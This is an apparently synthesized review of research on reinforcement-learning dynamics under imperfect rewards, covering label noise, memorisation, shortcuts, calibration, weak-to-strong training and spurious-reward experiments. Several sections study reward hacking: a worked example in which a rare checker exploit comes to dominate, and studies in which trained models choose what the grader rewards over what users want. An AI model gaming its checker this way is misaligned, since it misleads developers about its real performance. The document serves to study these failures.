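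### A rare exploit that passes more often

Suppose instead that the model has three behaviours. It gives an honest correct answer 50% of the time, and the checker passes 80% of these. It makes an honest mistake 49% of the time, and 10% of these pass. The remaining 1% of its answers use an exploit that passes 95% of the time.

The wrong answers as a group pass 11.7% of the time, so J = 0.80 − 0.117 ≈ 0.68. By that measure the checker is fairly good, and the simple equation predicts that wrong answers will eventually disappear.

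The more general equations from Rad and colleagues do not require wrong answers to pass equally often. Let pᵢ be the share of behaviour i and rᵢ its pass rate. The overall pass rate q is the sum of all pᵢrᵢ, and the expected advantage is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − q)/σ. Each share then changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢ (pᵢAᵢ − Σ pⱼ²Aⱼ).

At the start, the advantages are about +0.69 for correct answers, −0.72 for mistakes and +0.99 for the exploit. The exploit has the highest advantage, but the equation multiplies each advantage by the behaviour's share, which gives 0.34 for correct answers and only 0.01 for the exploit. The shares then change approximately as follows, with time in units of 1/η.

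| Time | Correct answers | Honest mistakes | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 1,240 | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 4,650 | 99% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 4,800 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

At first, correct answers become more common, and both mistakes and the exploit become rarer. Once mistakes have almost disappeared, a correct answer scores close to the group average, so further training reinforces it little. The exploit still scores above average, so it grows and eventually takes over. Climbing from its low point back to 1% takes about 3,400 units of time, but reaching 50% takes only about 150 more. A developer who stopped watching before time 4,000 would have seen a model that was almost always honest.

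As mistakes disappear, the exploit makes up a growing share of the wrong answers, so J falls. It turns negative once that share passes 82%, and ends at 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, so their formula for J still applies at each moment, but a positive J at the start does not guarantee a good outcome. The behaviour with the highest pass rate eventually dominates. If the exploit passed only 75% of the time, correct answers would dominate instead.

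The honest ceiling in this example is 80%, and the exploit raises the measured score to 95%. The developer has only kept training after honest improvement stopped, without setting a target above the ceiling. A demand for 90% would be one reason to keep training.

The times depend heavily on the update rule. Rad and colleagues also describe a version that penalises each update for moving far from the current model. The equation then becomes

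dpᵢ/dt = η pᵢAᵢ,

and the exploit grows from the beginning, reaching 50% after about 10/η instead of 4,800/η. This penalty differs from the usual one for leaving the original model, which could stop the exploit's growth altogether.

Chance could make a real run depart widely from the average path, because at the exploit's low point in the table, only about one in 200 groups of eight would contain it. Real networks also use the same parameters for many behaviours, so training on one can make another more or less common.

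### Starting frequency in practice

The company Prime Intellect measured how quickly rare behaviours spread in a real, though small, language model. In the experiments for Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers secretly rewarded Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for using a particular word. The total reward was

(1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward,

where the visible part scored the stated task, the hidden part was 1 if the word appeared, and w set the balance. The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 responses per step.

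One set of runs asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word each time.

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The starting frequency predicted the delay fairly well. Prime Intellect estimates that above 1%, each doubling of the frequency saves three to five steps. This fits the faster of the two update rules better. Under that rule, halving a rare behaviour's share adds a roughly fixed delay, while under the slower one it at least doubles the delay. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only seven steps longer. A rare exploit in a real run may therefore emerge much sooner than the 4,800/η in the example.

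Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this only for word frequencies down to about 0.16%. At that rate, a run of 12,800 responses would include the word about 20 times even without any learning. The published frequencies all match whole-number counts out of 640. If that was the sample size, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

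The "Tuesday" run also shows why treating behaviours as separate is a simplification. Rewarding "Tuesday" made "iron" 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common, apparently because the model had switched to a different kind of story.

### When the visible task stops giving a signal

Another set of runs is more relevant to unreachable targets. The model had to write about the benefits of exercise while meeting nine formal requirements, such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. The hidden word was "silver".

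When the visible reward was the average over all nine requirements, it rose from 0.67 to 0.95, and "silver" reached half the responses after 58 steps. When the model had to meet all nine to earn any visible reward, that reward stayed near zero, and "silver" reached half the responses after 38 steps. When the visible reward was the average over seven requirements, this took 77 steps.

Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two rewards. If responses differ in visible reward, much of each update goes towards the visible task. If they all score zero on that task, only the hidden word makes their rewards differ. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would then give the word a full-sized advantage, however small its weight w.

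The same thing happened when the visible task was too easy. "Silver" took 47 steps when only the easiest requirement counted and 51 when meeting any one requirement was enough, with perfect visible scores from the start in both cases. So uniform visible scores helped the hidden reward, and an unreachable target is only one way to produce them. Prime Intellect reports one figure per condition, so variation between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

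The comparison between the average and the all-or-nothing score comes close to testing whether targets above irreducible noise encourage gaming, because the model, prompts and number of steps stayed the same. But the model's ability, rather than random noise, limited its success, and the researchers had planted a reward for "silver" that the model could collect without succeeding at the task. The result shows that an unreachable task can make a model adopt an exploit faster when the exploit already earns reward, but not that such an exploit will exist.

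Attempts to block the word sometimes backfired. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which appears in "silver", also made the visible task harder, and the word spread further. With an instruction not to write about metals, the takeoff came at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely in models this small.

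### Traits that spread across tasks

Developers usually train on many tasks at once, and a trait such as flattery can appear in all of them. Under the faster update rule, the share of answers to a prompt that have a trait changes at a rate equal to the product of η, that share, and those answers' average advantage. Flattery therefore becomes more common if flattering answers score above average, even if only because they also tend to be correct.

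*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

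Varied training environments could favor general strategies over narrow tricks. If training spreads 10,000 groups evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in at most 100 groups, while a strategy of working out what each checker accepts can earn rewards in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against that probability on log-log axes, is nearly a straight line.

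The model's starting point can also work against such a strategy. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a common behaviour appears in more rollouts, so training strengthens it more often. The equations from Rad and colleagues also contain such an effect. Honest habits from before reinforcement learning could therefore hold back a higher-scoring exploit for a long time, as in the three-behaviour example.

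Evidence from trained models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported that the same method showed no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the difference in results neither confirms nor refutes the prediction about variety.

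## Experiments on classifiers trained with noisy labels

In supervised learning, an experimenter can add the label noise and so know the performance ceiling exactly. The classifiers in these experiments cannot interfere with their grading, but the experiments can still test for three of the suspected effects: memorised labels, inflated confidence and reliance on shortcuts.

### Fitting random labels

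Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Because the images then carry no information about the labels, no classifier can expect to match more than 10% of new labels or achieve an expected log loss below ln 10, about 2.30 nats. An image network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. On test images it scored 9.78%, compared with 85.75% for the same network trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

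The training score was 90 points above the ceiling, and none of that surplus carried over to new images. This is memorisation, with no sign of gaming. There was little warning of it, because the researchers hadn't changed any training settings and fitting random labels took only modestly longer than fitting true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle, pointing out that training error is low with either set of labels, so neither that error nor the size of the network explains why networks do well on real data.

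Real datasets contain both right and wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and test error rose steadily with the noise. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks were still getting many training labels wrong, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks had learned the patterns that many images share before they memorised individual exceptions.

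A developer can therefore stop training near the peak. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), early stopping largely prevented the damage from 40% label noise. The developer doesn't need clean labels to find the peak if the errors are random. With two classes and a flip rate of η, a classifier that is right a fraction a of the time matches a fraction

η + (1 − 2η)a

of the noisy labels. At a flip rate of 20%, a classifier that is 90% accurate scores 74% and a perfect one scores 80%, so the noisy score still puts them in the right order.

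If training stopped only at 90% validation accuracy on those noisy labels, it would continue past the peak and into memorisation. A larger training budget would have the same effect, even without a target.

Other restraints slow memorisation. Arpit and colleagues tried several and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the best at hindering the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones. But even with such restraints, a network in the ImageNet experiment fitted about 90% of the random labels.

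### How memorisation inflates confidence

A network keeps changing after it has fitted every label. With two classes, it produces a number z, called a logit, and converts z into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If its prediction matches the label, the log loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which continues to fall as z grows but never reaches zero.

In the rain example, ten days might have the same instrument readings, eight of them wet and two dry. If the network's only input is the readings, its best logit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives a forecast of 80%. A higher logit would add more loss on the two dry days than it would remove on the eight wet ones.

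Suppose the records also contain irrelevant details that differ from day to day. A large network can use them to memorise the two dry days. Every training prediction is then correct, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the logits larger. For example, doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every logit and lowers the loss on all ten days without changing any predicted label.

| Size of logit | Confidence | Training loss, all labels fitted (nats) | Expected loss on new days (nats) |
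|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

The last column assumes that the network forecasts rain on new days as confidently as it did in training. Its accuracy on new days stays at 80% throughout.

In the simplest case, this growth has no limit. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, restate a theorem by Soudry and co-authors about logistic regression, a one-layer classifier trained with log loss. If some weights classify every training item correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Confidence on the training data then depends mostly on how long training runs.

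The same thing happens in ordinary image classifiers with no added noise. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The smaller network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the larger one was more accurate but much too confident. Calibration error grew with depth and width. It shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even past the value that gave the best accuracy. These patterns fit the account above, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes. They also did not vary the noise rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse noisy labels make the problem.

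Later image classifiers were somewhat better calibrated. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), most models were slightly overconfident on data like their training data and more overconfident on less familiar data. Neither set of figures necessarily applies to today's chatbots, which go through further training with different rewards.

Inflated confidence of this kind is overfitting, and a developer who scores forecasts on fresh outcomes will see it.

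### When fitting the noise does little harm

A network can fit wrong labels and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that this can happen in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, even when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the training labels. The network fits every label, including the corrupted ones, and its test error is still as low as any method could guarantee in that setting. The proof requires the two classes to be well separated.

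A classifier can fit mislabelled items and still classify new ones well if it makes a tiny exception around each mislabelled item and follows the general pattern everywhere else, because new items rarely land on the exceptions. This is easier when the data have very many dimensions, since even similar items then differ in many irrelevant details. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results showing this for neural networks need many more dimensions than data points, and it studies data of fixed dimension as the more realistic case.

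Most practical cases probably lie between harmless and disastrous. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting benign when a method's error approaches the Bayes error as the dataset grows, and catastrophic when the method ends up arbitrarily bad. It argues that researchers should study a regime in between. The earlier method of copying the label of the most similar training item falls in that regime, since it matched 68% of new labels when 80% was possible. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* proves that with noisy labels the excess error can persist however large the dataset becomes. In its experiments, random labels in CIFAR10 prevented benign overfitting, and wider networks were less affected. Arpit and colleagues had also found that noise harmed larger networks less on MNIST, and they suggested that spare capacity lets a network store the exceptions without disturbing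 the general pattern.

Frei and colleagues' theorem concerns only how often the predicted class is right, so good accuracy here does not imply good calibration. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found that miscalibration peaked around the interpolation threshold, where a model becomes just large enough to fit all its training data.

In the same study, the peak disappeared after temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the single number that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. In the rain table, dividing a logit of 8 by about 5.8 brings the forecast back to 80%. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class the model predicts, so it can reduce overconfidence but can't correct memorised mistakes or a learned shortcut.

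### Shortcuts that predict the errors

Label noise can lead a classifier to rely on a shortcut in two ways. In the simpler case, the shortcut predicts the noisy labels better than the intended feature does. Arjovsky and co-authors built such a shortcut in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They sorted MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. Then they coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label after the flip 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

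A model that uses the digit's shape perfectly can match 75% of these labels, while one that uses only colour matches 85% of the training labels on average. Ordinary training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set, so it had relied mainly on colour. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set.

The honest ceiling here, meaning the best accuracy a model can reach from shape alone, is 75%. A model can beat it on new data from the same source by using colour, which comes close to gaming. The random flips made shape less predictive, but the model could beat the ceiling only because the experimenters gave it a cue that carried information about the flips. About two points of the 87.4% probably come from memorised labels, since no use of shape and colour together beats 85% on new data when the two training sets are equally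 large.

The experiment did not vary the noise rate or set a target. The shortcut could also be corrected. The method that Arjovsky and co-authors were testing, which penalises a network for relying on relationships that differ between training sets, raised test accuracy to 66.9%.

### Random errors that favour a shortcut

Random errors can also strengthen a shortcut that says nothing about them. Qiao and Low explain why with a count of how many labels a classifier has to memorise. Suppose there are n training items, a shortcut matches the true class a fraction γ of the time, and random flips then change a fraction η of the labels. A classifier that uses the intended feature has to memorise only the flipped labels, of which there are nη. One that uses the shortcut has to memorise

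n(1 − γ + (2γ − 1)η).

A classifier that uses the intended feature therefore has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) fewer items than one that uses the shortcut, and this difference shrinks as the noise grows. With 1,000 items, clean labels and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, the classifier memorises 0 items if it uses the intended feature and 150 if it uses the shortcut. At 25% noise it memorises 250 and 325, so the difference halves from 150 to 75.

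The theorem covers linear classifiers with far more dimensions than data points, and it requires that the intended feature would separate the classes perfectly if the labels were clean. Gradient descent on such a classifier tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised item adds to the weights. If the shortcut needs smaller weights than the intended feature, enough noise can make the solution that uses the shortcut the one with the smallest weights overall.

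The effect depends on the model fitting the noise in a limited dataset. Qiao and Low show that, with unlimited data, the best solution under log loss is still to predict the true class with confidence 1 − η, and the shortcut has no advantage. More data also increases the number of items the model can avoid memorising by using the intended feature.

They tested this on coloured digits with a small network trained for 5,000 steps. Colour matched the class 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing. The table compares ordinary training with Arjovsky and co-authors' method.

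| Training labels flipped | Flipped labels fitted, ordinary training | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, Arjovsky's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 26.6% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| 10% | 31.7% | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| 15% | 53.7% | 63.1% | 76.6% |
| 25% | 74.5% | 39.5% | 73.2% |

The 39.5% test accuracy is the most informative result. Three-quarters of the training labels were still correct, so memorising the incorrect ones should have left the network above the 50% expected from guessing. A score well below 50% suggests that it was following colour, whose correlation with the label is reversed in the test set. If the flips were independent of colour, as they are in the theory, shape still predicted the noisy labels better than colour did, at 75% against 67.5%.

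Of the supervised experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the idea that training past a noise ceiling promotes shortcuts. But the colour shortcut only made the training labels easier to fit, and did not help the network score above that ceiling on new data. A network that ignored colour would have done better on new digits from the same source.

The results on photographs were less clear. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and about 95% of its training images pair the bird with its usual background. Qiao and Low found that, with ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 86.7% to 61.4% at 10% noise and 48.8% at 25%. Average accuracy fell even further, from 91.9% to 63.6% and then 50.3%. The network got worse on every kind of image and showed no sign of relying more on the background. Results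 on photographs of faces were similar, and the methods that had helped with coloured digits no longer had a consistent advantage.

Qiao and Low suggest some reasons for the difference. The photograph experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet and selected early checkpoints, and both choices limit memorisation. A shortcut in a photograph may also be no easier to learn than the intended feature, whereas colour is much simpler than the shape of a digit.

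This kind of failure can occur even when all the labels are correct. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers with noisy inputs, where one feature is reliable in every setting and another's relation to the class varies between settings. For suitable choices of the signal strengths and the number of dimensions, any learning method that fits all the training data with some margin will, with high probability, produce a classifier that relies so heavily on the unreliable feature that it does no better than guessing in some setting. A method that doesn't have to fit every training example can avoid this. Some classifiers fit the data and ignore the unreliable feature, but the training data don't contain enough information to find them. The theorem supports the worry about demanding a perfect training score, though it shows only that such cases exist.

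### Noise also weakens the remedies

Several methods for removing shortcuts identify training items with a high loss, on the assumption that the shortcut fails on them. Mislabelled items also have a high loss. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested one such method, Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group of images with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 52.2% with 30% of them flipped. Their own method, which weights training images by how closely they resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set, still reached 85.3%. The comparison shows that Group DRO failed under label noise, but because they did not run ordinary training on the noisy labels, it does not show that noise increased the use of the shortcut.

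They also flipped labels only in the rare groups, such as land birds on water. At a flip rate of 60%, most labels in those groups match the background instead of the bird, so the error is systematic and a model that relies on the background will match more labels than one that recognises every bird. Worst-group accuracy for a method that corrects each label by comparing it with similar images fell from 88.1% at a flip rate of 10% to 7.5% at 60%. The method of Jo and colleagues still reached 78.3% at 60%, helped by its clean reference set.

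Ordinary datasets may contain milder versions of this. A common source of label error in ImageNet is a picture that shows several objects but has only one label. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) looked at classes where models did much worse on images with a strong misleading cue. In those classes, 42% of the strong-cue images contained more than one object, many times the average rate of label error. An experiment that flips labels independently of the image will miss this connection between cues and label errors.

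### Learning from a weaker model's labels

When another model supplies the labels, most of the errors are likely to be systematic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) studies this case by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. As in the vault example, a model that imitates its supervisor's mistakes can score higher on those labels than one that answers every question correctly.

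Burns and co-authors hope that the strong model can already do the task well enough that training only needs to draw out that ability. The strong model should then be able to disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong. They suggest that adding a loss term that encourages confidence in the strong model's own answers may help it do so.

Later theory gives a reason not to push the training loss too low. For tasks with numerical outputs, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount they disagree. A strong model that reproduces its teacher exactly therefore has no guaranteed gain. For classification, the paper derives limits on accuracy and calibration that depend on how good the teacher is. It concludes that too much training makes the strong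 model overfit the teacher's labels, and its experiments with language models support the theory.

Copying the mistakes of a weak teacher model counts as gaming, and it is harder to detect than memorising random noise. Held-out labels with random errors still show when accuracy starts to fall. But if the weak model also labelled the validation set, the model that copies it most closely gets the highest validation score, so choosing when to stop training requires at least some labels from a more reliable source.

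## Experiments on language models rewarded on random outcomes or wrong answer keys

A classifier learns directly from its labels. In reinforcement learning, the label determines a reward, and the training algorithm rescales that reward before the language model learns from it. The algorithm is therefore another possible source of overconfidence.

### Forecasting random outcomes

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning produces calibrated forecasts when chance partly decides the outcome. The reward was log loss with the sign reversed, so the best policy was to state the true probability.

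The first task had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of "yes", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer was drawn at random with that probability. The "model" was only a table that learned how often to choose each forecast from 1% to 99% in each category.

The second task used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from laboratory experiments that turned down about 2,000 genes in cells, one at a time. The model had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The test questions were about genes that were not in the training data.

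Bereket and Leskovec compared four algorithms. Two were GRPO with and without the division by the group's standard deviation. The other two were RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, and PPO, which compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic task | Accuracy, synthetic task | ECE, gene task | Accuracy, gene task |
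|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the synthetic task, the accuracy ceiling is about 75%, which comes from always choosing the likelier answer, and all four algorithms reached it. Standard GRPO did so by forecasting 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and 1% for every category below it. The gap between its 99% confidence and 75% accuracy accounts for its calibration error of 0.24.

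These forecasts also earned less reward. On this task, stating the true probabilities gives an average log loss of about 0.50 nats, forecasting 50% every time gives 0.69, and forecasting 1% or 99% gives about 1.16. GRPO therefore left the model with a worse score than forecasting 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the categories. This overconfidence was not gaming, because gaming raises the measured score.

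On the gene task, the reward on validation data began to fall early in the GRPO run. Tracking this reward would have revealed the problem, but tracking only accuracy would not. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because the other three algorithms also went through the training data up to 15 times and stayed well calibrated on new genes.

### Why the division favours extreme forecasts

GRPO samples several forecasts for the same question and scores them all against one outcome. Let p be the true probability of "yes" and q one of the forecasts. If the answer is "yes", the group's rewards have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁; if it is "no", they have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Bereket and Leskovec show that, for large groups, the expected advantage of q is approximately

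p (ln q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(ln(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀.

Without σ₁ and σ₀, this expression is highest at q = p. With them, it is highest at a forecast q* whose odds are

q*/(1 − q*) = [p/(1 − p)] × (σ₀/σ₁).

If all the forecasts in a group are close to some value m, σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1 − m), because a small change in a forecast q changes ln q in proportion to 1/m and ln(1 − q) in proportion to 1/(1 − m). When m is 50%, the ratio is 1 and there is no bias. But if the true probability is 80% and the model already forecasts 80%, the favoured odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a forecast of 94%. Once the model forecasts 94%, the favoured odds are 4 × 16 = 64, or 98.5%. The favoured forecast stays above the model's current one until it reaches the highest forecast available.

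Dividing by the standard deviation does this by shrinking the penalty for being confidently wrong. When a group of confident forecasts turns out wrong, small differences between them produce large differences in reward, so GRPO divides by a large standard deviation. The Brier score gives the same ratio m/(1 − m), and Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for it.

This failure requires randomness, since a model can't be too confident about an outcome that is certain. But the other three algorithms handled the same randomness well, so randomness alone didn't cause the overconfidence. The earlier argument that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts still holds for the expected reward, but GRPO with the division does not faithfully maximise that reward.

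This result is narrower than the claim that reinforcement learning on noisy outcomes makes models overconfident. Most RLVR uses a pass-or-fail reward that ignores stated confidence, so overconfidence after such training needs a different explanation.

### The claim that wrong rewards work

The case that training tolerates wrong answer keys rests largely on *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively less informative ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

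| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had been the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Chance alone (half of all answers) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

With the random reward, every answer had an expected reward of 50%, so the model had nothing to exploit. Its benchmark score rose without any informative signal, which suggests that training strengthened something the model could already do.

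Shao and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the model more often writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, these answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. This can explain only part of the improvement, because if every answer had used code at the original success rate, overall accuracy would have been 60.9%, but training with the random reward raised it to 70.8%.

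In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues propose a mechanism by which random rewards could strengthen common habits. GRPO limits how far an update can change the probability of each token, a small unit of text. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so the limit leaves a net push towards common ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies this limit and concludes that under random rewards the updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

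Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the main evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did for 3.8%. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In Shao and colleagues' own tests on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, the alternative rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

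Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards can raise scores even without leaked test questions. On a set of logic problems called Operation, which neither model could complete from memory, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. With correct rewards, the models reached 82.4% and 76.0%. On tasks where a model was already weak, random rewards usually had no effect or lowered its score. For example, Llama's MATH-500 score fell from 32.5% to 26.8%.

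Some of the reported gains may also come from baselines that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official and standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes give it a high score before any training.

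Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains unresolved. Whatever the cause, a benchmark score that rises after training on bad rewards is poor evidence that the model learned from those rewards.

### Random flips

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept the correct answer key but reversed the reward on randomly chosen questions, so that every wrong answer earned 1 and every right answer 0. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with none reversed. At 50%, the reward carried no information and training failed.

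This fits the analysis by Rad and colleagues, in which learning continues as long as the checker passes good answers more often than bad ones. But that analysis doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed.

Accuracy in this experiment started at about 5%, while Wu and colleagues measured 40.8% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. Much of the rise from 5% to 72% therefore probably came from the model learning to present its answers as the prompt required, which is easy to learn from a noisy reward.

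Whether the noise affects whole questions or single answers also matters. Lv and colleagues expected flips of single answers to do little more than slow training down. But according to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that these flips did more harm than flips of whole groups on programming tasks. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

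GRPO's formula may explain this. If all eight answers to a question are right, reversing all eight rewards leaves every advantage at zero, but reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of about −2.65, even though it is also right.

### The rebuttal

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as a key. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise that key's answer written in a different form.

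To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find supposedly wrong answers that matched a valid one. They removed 16.4% of the answers this way, which left 12,769 problems. Some of the removed answers may really have been wrong, because GPT-5 Pro can make mistakes, but removing them only made the dataset smaller. A manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no errors.

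They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong keys. Accuracy was lower than with correct keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Making even 10% of the keys wrong lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

The two sides' results are closer than their titles suggest. Wrong keys lowered MATH-500 scores by 5 points in the original experiment and by 9 in the new one, which used different training software. Zhu and Kang's model still did better than before training when it had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, however, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training, so it had lost some correct answers it used to find occasionally.

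Random keys did much more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with unrelated answers, such as a random whole number up to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting level. The model will hardly ever match such keys, but if one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9. With no correct keys in the data, the reward can reinforce only these lucky matches. That may explain the drop in accuracy, though Zhu and Kang did not test it.

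Gupta and Joshi explain the conflicting results by the type of error. Lv and colleagues' random flips had no pattern, while the wrong keys in the other dataset were the model's own mistakes. Repetition may also matter. In 150 steps of 128 questions, Lv and colleagues' model saw about 19,000 of its 57,000 questions, so it probably saw none twice. Zhu and Kang trained on their data three times. Their model's accuracy with wrong keys peaked at about step 200, when it had seen each problem once, and then fell.

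### Higher reward and lower entropy

During training, Zhu and Kang's model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias, in which the model earns reward for answers it already tends to give and stops trying others.

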